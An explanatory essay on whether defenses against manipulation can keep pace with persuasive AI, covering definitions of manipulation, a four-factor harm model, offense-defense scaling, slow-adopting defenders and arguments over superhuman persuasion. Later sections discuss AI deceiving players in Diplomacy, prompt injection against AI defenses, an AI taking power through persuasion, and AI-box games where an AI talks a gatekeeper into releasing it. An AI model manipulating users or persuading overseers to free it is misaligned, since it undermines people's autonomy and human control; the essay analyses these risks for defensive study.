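# Whether defenses against manipulation can keep pace with AI persuaders

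## Persuasion, manipulation and what it means for defenses to keep pace

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Doctors, campaigners, salespeople and swindlers all do it. So do large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can converse on nearly any subject. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report that AI now persuades people more effectively than expert humans do in written conversation.

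Suspicion, bank checks on unusual payments, and laws against false advertising already help protect people from dishonest persuaders. Most of these protections developed in response to human manipulators, who get tired and can talk to only a few people at once. Whether they will still work as AI persuaders improve depends partly on facts about AI and partly on the definitions of "manipulation" and "keeping pace", since each term has more than one reasonable meaning.

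### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgment. This definition follows *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which uses persuasion as an umbrella term for rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases (predictable errors in judgment) or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decisions. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a special case of manipulation, but a manipulator can also use true statements to play on fear or guilt. Threats that leave no real choice count as coercion, not persuasion.

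Other writers define these terms differently. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasizes that a manipulator influences people without their full understanding of what is going on. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, define AI persuasion as any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs, and deliberately leave out intent. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, although Google did not intend to convince him of that.

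These are mostly differences over labels. The harder disagreement is over which acts count as manipulation at all, and here philosophers have found a counterexample to nearly every proposal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, groups most definitions into three families:

- **Bypassing reason.** The manipulator gets around the target's deliberation, usually by hiding the influence. But nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips happen in plain view, and most people call them manipulative. If the definition widens to cover any non-rational influence, it takes in graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.
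- **Trickery.** The manipulator leads the target into a false belief, an unfitting emotion or some other mistake, as Iago does to Othello. Nagging and emotional blackmail need not involve a trick.
- **Pressure.** The manipulator makes refusal costly, though less costly than a coercer would. This handles nagging well and misses pure misdirection, and most of the philosophers who propose it mean it to cover only some cases.

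Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers the cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen concludes that manipulation is a cluster concept, meaning that acts resemble the clear cases to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill argues that, for many purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that troubles us and asking whether it really is a problem.

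*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) found that notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and that no consensus definition exists. Intent is especially hard to apply to a machine. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) relays one proposal, under which an AI system aims for an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognize the outcome when it happens, predicts that its action will lead to it, and stands to gain from it. A regulator with only a conversation transcript can verify very little of this.

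Honest and manipulative persuasion also occur in the same conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues rely on the distinction between the two but concede that it is hard to sustain in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise while shaming the client about his body. A surgeon who reports a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate tells the truth but also makes the patient more likely to agree to the operation.

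The unclear line between persuasion and manipulation matters for defenses because many measurements ignore the distinction. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts any significant shift of opinion, in people or in other AI models, as successful "persuasion and manipulation". By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded 82.6% of the time and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 98.8%, but neither figure measures how much of the shifting was manipulative. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, sees similar experiments as good news because the persuasion in them depended crucially on evidence and argument. If he is even partly right, a defense that stopped AI from changing anyone's mind would do a lot of damage. A good defense has to make manipulation less successful while leaving honest argument mostly unaffected. It is hard to judge whether a one-sided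 but accurate political message is manipulative, although an invented investment return is a fairly easy case however philosophers define manipulation.

### Three layers of defense

A defense is anything that lowers the harm done by manipulation. Defenses fall into three layers according to where they act.

The innermost layer of defense is the target's own judgment. Inoculation, for example, exposes people to weakened versions of manipulation techniques so that they recognize the real ones later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes extending the method to distortions in what AI systems tell their users. Its author's classroom experience suggests that this may take longer and deeper engagement than the brief exercises that work against misinformation, but the paper leaves open whether brief exercises would be enough.

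Tools and institutions form a layer of defense around the target. *LLM Wardens* (2026) tests one such tool, a "warden", which is a second AI system that oversees the user's conversation with a possibly manipulative AI and leaves the decision to the user. A bank that delays a suspicious transfer belongs to the same layer. Unlike suspicion or a warning, the delay can prevent the loss even when the customer completely believes the story.

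The outermost layer of defense limits the persuader or its access to people. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only where they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". That threshold leaves a gap. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that a low level of harm to each individual may add up to large harm across a society.

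The layers have different weak points. A national law is hard to enforce against a foreign operator, and Burtell and Woodside point out that anyone with enough computing power can run an AI model once its developer has released it openly. A warden helps only the people who use one. People can use their own judgment anywhere, but each person has to be trained individually.

### Harm as a product of four numbers

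To say whether defenses are keeping pace, one needs a quantity to watch. Total harm from manipulation over a year breaks down like this:

harm = attempts × share of people reached × success rate after defense × damage per success

Attempts are manipulators' approaches, counted as one per person targeted. The share reached is the fraction of those people who read the message or take the call. The success rate is the fraction of the people reached who then do or believe what the manipulator wanted, given whatever defenses they have. Damage per success is the average loss in those cases. Multiplying the four gives the total damage exactly, because each measure after the first covers only the people counted in the step before it.

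Defenses keep pace if this product does not grow as persuaders improve. The success rate alone cannot settle the matter, as some invented figures for a text-message scam show:

| | Attempts | Share reached | Success rate | Damage per success | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scammers | 1,000,000 | 10% | 2% | $500 | $1,000,000 |
| AI scammers, warier public | 10,000,000 | 10% | 1% | $500 | $5,000,000 |
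| AI scammers, better message filters | 10,000,000 | 0.5% | 3% | $500 | $750,000 |

In the second row, the public is twice as hard to fool, but harm is five times larger because AI has made attempts so cheap that there are ten times as many. The success rate would have to fall to 0.2% to keep harm at its original level. In the third row, the AI scammers are more persuasive than the human ones were, with a success rate of 3%, but harm is down by a quarter because hardly any of their messages arrive.

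Limits on the persuader mainly reduce the number of attempts and the share reached. Judgment and wardens lower the success rate. The bank's delay reduces or cancels the damage.

The share reached usually gets too little weight. Simon argues that persuading people is easy but getting their attention is hard. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional campaign methods. At those prices, a fixed budget persuades 1.3 to 2.1 times as many voters, which is a real gain but far below the tenfold increase in the table. The estimate may make defense look easier than it is, however, if the persuader is a chatbot that people already open every day, because nobody then has to pay to get their attention. Burtell and Woodside imagine a virtual romantic partner that recommends restaurants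 that have paid for the mention, or casts doubt on a candidate after a televised debate.

Manipulation attempts and their success also need to be measured separately. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how often it changed people's beliefs or behavior. Training a model to attempt manipulation less often therefore does not show that its remaining attempts will fail.

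The product has limitations. Blocking one channel may only move the attacks to another (displacement), so the sum has to cover all channels. A filter that stops the clumsiest messages will raise the success rate among those that get through, even though nobody has become more gullible. Some damage, such as a changed vote, has no obvious price. A failed attempt also adds nothing to the product, but Akbulut and colleagues hold that trying to subvert someone's reasoning wrongs that person whether or not it works. They call this process harm and distinguish it from outcome harm, which the four numbers measure.

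### The two positions

One camp expects AI to outpace defenses built for human manipulators. Burtell and Woodside note that an AI system can draft many replies and send the one most likely to persuade, and that it is not limited by fatigue or concern for its reputation. It can also tailor its message to each of millions of people. El-Sayed and colleagues add that a chatbot can adjust its manipulation after each answer and move a person in steps too small to notice, in too many conversations for humans to review. This camp also argues that people had thousands of years to develop laws and norms against one another's tricks, whereas AI may change so quickly that new kinds of failure appear before anyone has a response. Burtell and Woodside consider bans, labels that identify AI, AI trained to be truthful, and legal remedies, and judge none of them airtight. For example, people who know from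 a label that they are talking to a machine may still believe it.

The other camp expects defenses to grow along with the threat. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the AI researcher Yann LeCun's reasoning from an interview. He forecasts that persuasive AI systems will have to get past each person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will work like a spam filter. In his view, the history of technology shows countermeasures continually emerging in response to new threats. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario in which a single AI system takes over the world. He wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is explicitly loyal to them, so that a super-persuader faces a person helped by a slightly weaker AI. He also wants information to come from more varied sources, so that no single one can mislead everyone at once. Buterin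 admits that getting everyone to adopt such AI in a short time would be very difficult, and suggests that protecting direct decision makers, such as politicians and civil servants, might be enough. This camp also expects institutions and public habits to adapt, as they did to earlier technologies.

Whether defenses keep pace depends heavily on how far the defender's AI lags behind the attacker's. Buterin writes that defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* challenges him to write out his scenario in detail, and predicts that he will have trouble explaining how the analyst tools get built. The worry is presumably that an assistant offers no protection if it comes from the system it should guard against. The two camps also tend to focus on different terms of the product. Tirelessness and low cost raise the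 number of attempts, while LeCun's filter cuts the share reached, and both can happen in the same year.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use a formal model to work out what happens to harm if, say, each extra dollar buys an attacker more than it buys a defender. Whether it does has to be measured, because a model that assumes the opposite would be just as internally consistent.

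The history of fraud includes real attackers who changed their tactics and losses counted year after year, both of which models lack. It comes closest to recording the whole product. However, most of those attackers were human. Banks that bear fraud losses also have a motive to fight fraud that may be missing where the damage is a false political belief.

Deceptive species and their victims, such as cuckoos and their host birds, have been adapting to each other since long before there were people, so biologists can study whether such contests settle down, escalate or end with a winner. The analogy to AI persuasion is loose, because natural selection works over generations, while people can pass laws and update software.

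Experiments are the best way to isolate the success rate. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Some participants chatted with a model that pushed one side of a question, and others read static cards that also favored one side, so a difference between the groups reflects the conversation rather than the slant. The results varied by country and subject, so no single figure can be assumed to apply everywhere. Experiments also fix or shrink the other terms. Researchers pay people to use the chatbot, so nearly everyone is within reach, and they cannot ethically cause serious harm, so they use small stakes in place of large ones.

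Observing AI in ordinary use captures people who can leave the conversation and who have something real to lose, but it lacks a comparison group. If a user's opinions drift over six months of conversation, an observer can rarely know how they would have changed otherwise. Covert manipulation is even harder to count because its most dangerous forms, according to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), work on people who do not fully realize how someone is shaping their judgment. Complaints will undercount it, and a rise in complaints may only mean that people have become better at noticing it.

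## Models of how attack and defense scale with investment

Manipulators and defenders can both buy better AI, so the outcome depends largely on who gains more when both sides improve. Security scholars have studied a version of this problem for decades. Their central concept, the offense-defense balance, compares how hard it is to attack successfully with how hard it is to prevent the attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who introduced the concept in 1978, argued that as attacking becomes easier, states feel more threatened by one another and are more tempted to strike first.

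Jervis described the offense-defense balance by how much spending on attack achieves relative to spending on defense, and by how much a state gains from moving first. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, set aside the first-move advantage and define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defense, the balance is 3:1.

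That ratio can change as both sides spend more, so $6 million would not necessarily be just enough to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) explain why in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* Suppose a country builds a wall along its border. A wall that covers half the border does little good because the attacker can go around it, so doubling its length makes it far more than twice as effective. The Maginot Line may be a real example. France did not extend it along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

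They therefore replace the single ratio with a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments. The function shows whether the attacker does better or worse as both budgets grow in a fixed ratio.

### Why more spending can help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe's first model is a ground invasion. In one version, the attacker can strike at any of ten points on a border, and each point has room for one unit of troops. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker fills as many points as it can, and must outnumber the defender by two to one at a point to break through. If each side has one unit, 0.8 attacking units get through. This rises to 1.2 with two or three units each, then falls to 0.8 with four and zero with five. With five units, the defender's line is only half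 full, but it holds because the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage at each point.

The second model concerns zero-days, software flaws unknown to the people who make and use the software. An attacker who finds a flaw can exploit it unless the defender has found it too. The following invented example has the same structure.

Suppose a system has 20 weaknesses. The attacker finds each one with probability x, and the defender independently finds and repairs each one with probability x. More investment by both sides raises x. The attacker can use a weakness only if the attacker has found it and the defender has missed it. This happens with probability x(1 − x), so the expected number of usable weaknesses is 20x(1 − x). The table also shows what happens if the defender cannot repair some weaknesses even after finding them.

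| Chance that each side finds a weakness (x) | All repairable: 20x(1 − x) | A quarter beyond repair: 20x(1 − 0.75x) | Half beyond repair: 20x(1 − 0.5x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.85 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.25 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.85 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

When every weakness can be repaired, early investment helps the attacker, because two parties who each find a few weaknesses will mostly find different ones. Later investment helps the defender, who eventually finds nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

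If a quarter of the weaknesses cannot be repaired, the number peaks at about 6.7 when x is two thirds and then declines only to 5, so the defender can find every weakness and still face more of them than at the start. If half cannot be repaired, the number never declines, and every increase in x helps the attacker.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give conditions that together guarantee their pattern. The attacker must be able to exploit gaps while investment is low. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point of attack, and full coverage of a point must make it safe. An attack that fails at every point must fail overall.

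Missile defense probably does not meet these conditions. A defender cannot fill the sky around a ship with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target. On average, 2 missiles get through when the attacker fires 10, and 20 get through when it fires 100, so growth on both sides always helps the attacker in this case.

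If a message filter catches a fixed share of scams and scammers send ten times as many, ten times as many get through, even though the filter also processes ten times as many. To keep the number that get through from growing, the filter has to catch a larger share as the volume rises.

### Which assumptions hold for persuasion

Garfinkel and Dafoe do not cover phishing or other attacks that deceive people, which they leave to future research. Their models can apply to persuasion only to the extent that human weaknesses behave like software flaws.

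Software is unusually easy to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, note that developers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch fully removes the flaw, and that automatic updates often deliver it to users. Social weaknesses are harder to fix. In one case they discuss, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of treating a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking. The habit is deeply ingrained and would be hard to break, and people would lose a useful way of identifying speakers. Telling people to trust less also has a drawback, because they may stop believing things that are true.

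Still, a defender doesn't always have to change the person. Shevlane and Dafoe expect that some technical, institutional or behavioral remedy will work in many cases. For example, a company could require staff to call back on a known number before they send money. The fraud would then fail even though employees still trusted familiar voices. In the model, a weakness is therefore beyond repair only if judgment, tools and institutions all fail to stop attackers from exploiting it. The share beyond repair is probably smaller for payments, which a bank can delay, than for political opinions, where there is usually no later step at which anyone could intervene.

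Many repairs to human judgment are also only partly effective. Someone who has learned that scammers invent emergencies may still panic when a caller says her son is in jail. If every repair blocks three attempts in four, the expected number of openings is again 20x(1 − 0.75x), the same as if a quarter of the weaknesses were beyond repair. The one-quarter figure is invented, and we can only get a better one by testing defenses on real people.

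The zero-day model also assumes that no new flaws appear while the two sides search. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defenders have the advantage in the long run if they can find the large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear. That condition seems hard to meet for persuasion, because each new kind of app gives manipulators another way to reach people, and young people have to learn about old tricks from scratch.

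**Equal investment.** The pattern can hold even when the two sides are not exactly equal. If the attacker always finds twice as many weaknesses as the defender, until it has found all 20, the number of usable weaknesses peaks at 10 instead of 5. It still falls to zero once the defender has found and repaired all of them.

Saturation protects defenders only if they keep investing until they reach it. Suppose there are 20 weaknesses, and the attacker finds each with probability x and the defender with probability y. The expected number that the attacker finds and the defender misses is 20x(1 − y). When x is 0.9, that number is 1.8 if y is 0.9, 9 if y is 0.5, and 16.2 if y is 0.1.

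The calculation also assumes that the two sides search independently. At x = 0.5, each side finds about 10 of the 20 weaknesses. The attacker can use none of its 10 if the defender found the same ones, and all of them if the defender found 10 others. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the same weaknesses as defenders, so more searching by defenders does little to stop attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is consistent with this when both sides search only a little, but not when they search a lot.

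Attackers and defenders who use automated tools might find more of the same flaws than people who search in their own ways. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that greater overlap would favor the defender. AI could have the same effect on manipulation. A developer can prompt its own model for ways to deceive a user, and prepare for the tactics that a manipulator using a similar model would find.

I doubt that knowing how an attack works helps defend people as much as it helps defend software. Flattery and false urgency are well known and still work. Knowledge can also help the attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, an AI model that University of Washington researchers built to generate fake news so that they could learn to detect it. When the researchers ran Grover's articles through its detector and kept the ones that passed, those articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could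 train on many of the new examples. A manipulator with a copy of a detector can do the same filtering before sending anything.

In the models, defenders can buy as much effort as they can afford, but human attention is hard to scale up. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes people sending software projects AI-generated reports of security flaws that do not exist. A language model writes such a report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to review it. A related attack adds a new flaw to a project by disguising it as a fix. The paper cites research on this attack in which the attacker's costs are about a thousandth of the defender's and automated defenses catch only around 62% of cases.

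If limited attention keeps a defender from finding more than 10 of the 20 weaknesses, an attacker who keeps improving will eventually be able to exploit the other 10. AI reviewers could raise that limit, but the same paper warns that AI defenses are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI will read.

Persuaders also struggle to get attention, as Simon argues. A thousand manipulators writing to the same person compete for the same few minutes, but a false bug report takes up a reviewer's time even if it fools nobody. Flooding is therefore likely to be most damaging to moderators, fraud investigators and others whose job is to check what comes in.

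### The case that defensive AI keeps up

The most hopeful argument is that progress in AI helps both sides. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the offense-defense balance for cyberattacks as critical but dynamic. An AI system that finds software vulnerabilities for an attacker can also find them for a defender, who may be able to patch them first. AI companies have announced agents to do this, and researchers have suggested using AI to rewrite large bodies of code more securely. The report argues that how the balance develops depends partly on choices about research funding, deployment standards and who gets access to the models.

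That passage is about attacks on computers, and the section it comes from leaves out phishing and other attacks that rely purely on deceiving people. The argument plausibly extends to persuasion, since a model that can write a manipulative message can probably also recognize one, and could explain the trick to the person receiving it. But an explanation doesn't protect a person as reliably as a patch protects a computer, because the person may read it and believe the manipulator anyway.

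Defenders might also get the best AI first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines what happens as training AI becomes cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs let more people build a model of any given quality, but also let the biggest spenders build better models than before. These spenders therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, and could use their lead to build defenses before weaker actors catch up. In the weakness model, y would be ahead of x.

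This head start helps defenders only if the leading companies use it for defense and keep their strongest models from spreading in the meantime. Pilz and colleagues also note that a performance ceiling shrinks the leaders' advantage. If there is a limit to how persuasive a message can be, cheaper models will eventually come close to it, although the limit would hold back the best persuaders too. Pilz and colleagues add that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attack may be so much easier that even superior models cannot provide a good defense.

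Experiments in computer security give some support to the hopeful view. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems against live opponents. It found no statistically significant difference between the success of attack and defense when a defense counted as successful only if it also kept the system available. This is evidence against the claim that AI inevitably favors attackers, but it does not establish that the two sides were equal. The contests also gave agents only 15 minutes, which was too short for longer chains of attack to finish reliably, whereas manipulators can spend weeks building trust.

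Just as a cyber defense must keep the system available, a defense against manipulation must let honest argument through. Even a defense that does so burdens the people it protects. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, attributes the frustration of remembering thirty passwords to the current balance between offense and defense. Similarly, in the model of war in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states are worst off when attackers have an intermediate advantage, because states must arm heavily to deter attacks and the wars that do break out are large. Constant suspicion could also be a heavy burden on a public, even if it succeeds in fending off manipulation.

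Lohn collects nine arguments that cyberattackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concludes that AI will not shift all of them in the same direction. Several of the attackers' advantages, such as choosing whom to strike and when, carry over directly to persuasion. One of the defenders' main advantages, control over their own systems, carries over less well. A company can choose its software and redesign its network, but most people have little say in how their messaging apps and social media feeds work.

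### Defenders who adopt late or never

Even excellent defensive AI helps only where someone uses it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) makes this objection to reasoning from Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which it says assumes that defenders recognize their risk and can invest soon enough. Google may fit that description, but Murphy and Stone argue that many companies, which they call trailing-edge organizations, do not. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

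Defenses often fail even when a remedy is available. In March 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security warned the credit bureau Equifax about a flaw in software it used. Equifax began patching immediately but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. They stole records on about 148 million Americans. An internal audit had recommended automatic patching years earlier.

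Murphy and Stone accept that AI will help defenders write fixes, review code and keep track of forgotten machines, and they expect defenders eventually to gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders on their networks. But they argue that these benefits will take time to arrive. Writing fixes is not the main bottleneck today, because many attacks succeed long after a fix exists, and trailing-edge organizations are short of the money and staff needed to install new tools. Bengio and colleagues add that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools without standard ways to check their quality, while attackers can use whatever works.

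In the example with 20 weaknesses, a few late adopters can matter a lot. Suppose everyone starts with x = 0.1, which leaves each defender with 1.8 usable weaknesses. Attackers then improve to 0.9. Nine in ten defenders do the same and are back at 1.8, but the rest stay at 0.1 and now have 16.2 each. The average nearly doubles to 3.24, and the late adopters account for half of the total. This assumes attackers spread their efforts evenly. If they can tell who is unprotected, they will concentrate on those people, which is an example of displacement.

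Many of these organizations were making a reasonable choice. Murphy and Stone suggest that they spent little on security because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI removes much of that protection by making each additional attack cheaper. The same reasoning applies to individuals. Suppose a con artist needs 20 hours to win a victim's trust and values the time at $10 an hour. The scheme is worthwhile only if the expected gain is above $200. If AI cuts the cost to $2, many more people become worth targeting, and most of them have never needed much defense.

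Individuals are in some ways an extreme case of the trailing edge, since they have no security staff. But they do not always have to adopt a defense themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish fixes that someone can impose centrally, such as a change to a website's code, from fixes that require action by many people. Murphy and Stone grant that people who use Apple's devices benefit from Apple's security spending. An email provider or phone maker could switch on a manipulation filter for all its customers at once, so the lag would depend on how quickly the company acted rather than on each customer.

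Whether a company installs a filter against manipulation depends on its incentives. A bank that bears fraud losses has a motive to install one, but a company that earns money when its own chatbot talks people into buying things has much less reason to, because the filter would interfere with sales.

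## Arguments over whether AI can out-persuade human judgment

How well defenses can cover the weaknesses in human judgment depends on how many weaknesses there are and how far a skilled persuader can exploit them. In the models of attack and defense, these were just numbers that somebody picked. People who try to settle the matter by argument disagree widely, partly because they use "superhuman persuasion" for at least three different claims:

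- **AI persuades better than the best humans.** This is only a comparison. If a skilled canvasser gets 4 people in 100 to sign a petition and an AI gets 8, the AI is twice as good, and 92 people still walk away.
- **AI can move most people on most matters.** This requires large effects on many subjects, including subjects on which people have already made up their minds.
- **AI can make nearly anyone do nearly anything.** This requires control over what people do, even when they have strong reasons to refuse. An example would be talking a nurse into handing over the keys to the drug cabinet.

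Evidence for the weaker claims does little to establish the stronger ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuades expert humans, but this doesn't show whether an AI could get the keys from the nurse.

An AI advantage over human persuaders could still matter a great deal on its own. Burtell and Woodside suggest in *Artificial Influence* that discussion between people could seriously degrade if AI systems more persuasive than 99% of humans spread without regulation. Many people's beliefs might then depend on a few systems and whoever runs them.

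### Why persuasion might outrun resistance

The argument for the stronger claims has four premises. Human minds change slowly, while AI improves quickly. An AI can search through many possible messages and learn from millions of conversations. It can study one person for months. People have never faced such a persuader, so nobody has tested their defenses against one. If all this is true, proponents argue, AI's ability to persuade will increasingly exceed people's ability to resist it.

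People learn and organizations change their rules, so a trick that works in January may fail by June, even though human brains change slowly and can't be patched. AI persuaders could also improve quickly and still reach a limit. A tic-tac-toe program can get better every year and still never beat a careful opponent, because good play always secures a draw. The speed of AI progress supports the stronger claims only if there is a lot of room for persuasion above the human level. Researchers can test this by measuring whether each generation of models persuades similar people more than the last, and whether the gains are shrinking.

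One reason to expect that AI could improve on human persuasion is that some strategies may be too intricate for a human to perfect. For example, a persuader might raise an awkward question, change the subject once the other person gets flustered, and return to the question a week later. A human has too few chances to learn exactly when this works and on whom, but an AI with records of millions of conversations might be able to learn it.

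Writing many drafts and picking the best one is less powerful than it sounds. In an example with invented numbers, the effects of possible messages follow a bell curve with an average of 2 percentage points and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 point. The table shows the expected effect of the message the AI picks, first if it predicts effects perfectly and then if its predictions have a correlation of only 0.3 with the real effects.

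| Drafts | Perfect predictions | Weak predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 pp | 2.0 pp |
| 10 | 3.5 pp | 2.5 pp |
| 1,000 | 5.2 pp | 3.0 pp |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 pp | 3.5 pp |

Even with perfect predictions, picking the best of a million drafts makes the message about three and a half times as effective as a single draft. That could easily be enough to beat the best human persuader, but it is far from enough to control anyone. Training could be more powerful than selection because it can raise the average quality of the drafts.

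Training an AI to persuade requires feedback. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who thinks people are hard to fool, pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a propagandist learns nothing from articles nobody reads. A chatbot gets an answer to every message, but the answer shows only whether the user seems to agree now, and a persuader usually cares about what the user will believe or do later.

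The best argument that AI could persuade most people is probably that it could study one person for months. Mercier himself expects that if AI gains an advantage, it will come from personalization. He thinks the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more of his readers if he could talk to each of them and answer their objections, which a book can't do.

Some of what an AI would need to out-persuade people already exists. Burtell and Woodside describe Cicero, an AI that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate in private. Cicero predicted the other players' intentions and wrote its messages accordingly. It came first in an online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Burtell and Woodside also cite a study in which users of the companion chatbot Replika fairly quickly became comfortable telling it intimate details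 of their lives.

In principle, an AI that could simulate a person accurately could test arguments on the simulation until one worked. But real life lacks the fixed rules and clear goal of a game of Diplomacy, and a chat history may reveal little about what would make someone betray an employer. The person also hears from friends and colleagues whom the AI doesn't control. Experiments can measure, at least over weeks, how much better an AI gets at persuading someone as it learns more about them.

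The argument that people have never faced such a persuader relies on evolutionary mismatch, the idea that instincts can fail in an environment unlike the one they evolved in. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, compared persuasive AI to junk food, which food scientists design to appeal to tastes that once led people to a healthy diet. Mercier replied that even most overweight people miss their ideal calorie intake by only about 10%, which he finds surprisingly good given the temptation. His reply is less reassuring than he intends, because small errors repeated every day are enough to make many people overweight.

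People's existing defenses against manipulation are untested against AI persuaders, which is a good reason to doubt that they will carry over, but they may still work. Someone who has never met an AI persuader can still ask a friend for advice or refuse to send money. The danger is greatest where people rely on signs of trustworthiness that used to be hard to fake, such as expert knowledge or months of patient attention. Burtell and Woodside warn that users may trust a model more than they should when it has been told to answer like a mental health professional.

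### What would follow if AI did pull ahead

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026), a philosophy paper, predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes. It argues that such systems may not be reliably truthful because of technical problems in training them. The main cost, according to the paper, is that people would be much less justified in believing things on the basis of arguments.

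Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. An undercutting defeater is a reason to stop trusting your evidence, but not to think your conclusion is false. If you learn that a red light is shining on a wall, the wall's red appearance is no longer much evidence of its color.

The same thing can happen to arguments, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose you think a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then you hear a convincing argument for it. If people can produce convincing arguments for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, you should now be 80% confident that the claim is true. If AI raises those figures to 95% and 85%, you should be only 53% confident. The argument may be just as convincing as before, but it is now only weak evidence for the claim.

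A public that understood this would be hard to manipulate and also hard to inform. Mercier expects something similar, agreeing with Wiblin that people who keep getting tricked would change their minds less. This would count against the claim that AI can move most people on most matters, but it would also make people less likely to accept true claims.

AI persuasion could also do serious harm without improving dramatically. Even if persuasion tools improve gradually and defenses improve too, people might still end up somewhat worse at working out what is true. That would make it harder for a society to notice and solve its other problems.

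Some argue that an AI only slightly more persuasive than humans could take power. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon gained control of whole countries without superhuman abilities, and such an AI could support many ambitious people at once, drop those who failed, and wait years for a crisis. Critics answer that societies notice attempts to seize power and push back, and that those three men were lucky to live when they did. The three also had organizations and armed followers, so their success doesn't show how much persuasion can achieve alone. The argument gives reason to think that taking power might not require an AI that can control nearly anyone, but it doesn't establish how likely a slightly superhuman persuader would be to succeed.

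### The AI-box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made a claim close to the strongest of the three. The web page *AI-Box Experiment* quotes him writing in 2002 that a "transhuman" mind could take over a human one through a text-only terminal. He argued that a dangerous AI would talk its way out of a "box", the isolated computer to which some people had proposed confining it for safety.

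He tested the idea with role-plays in which one person plays the AI and tries to persuade the other, the Gatekeeper, to release it. The post *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarizes the rules. The two talk by text for two hours, and the Gatekeeper has to keep talking. The AI player cannot offer real bribes or make real threats, and a release doesn't count if the Gatekeeper was tricked into it. Gatekeepers can win just by refusing for two hours.

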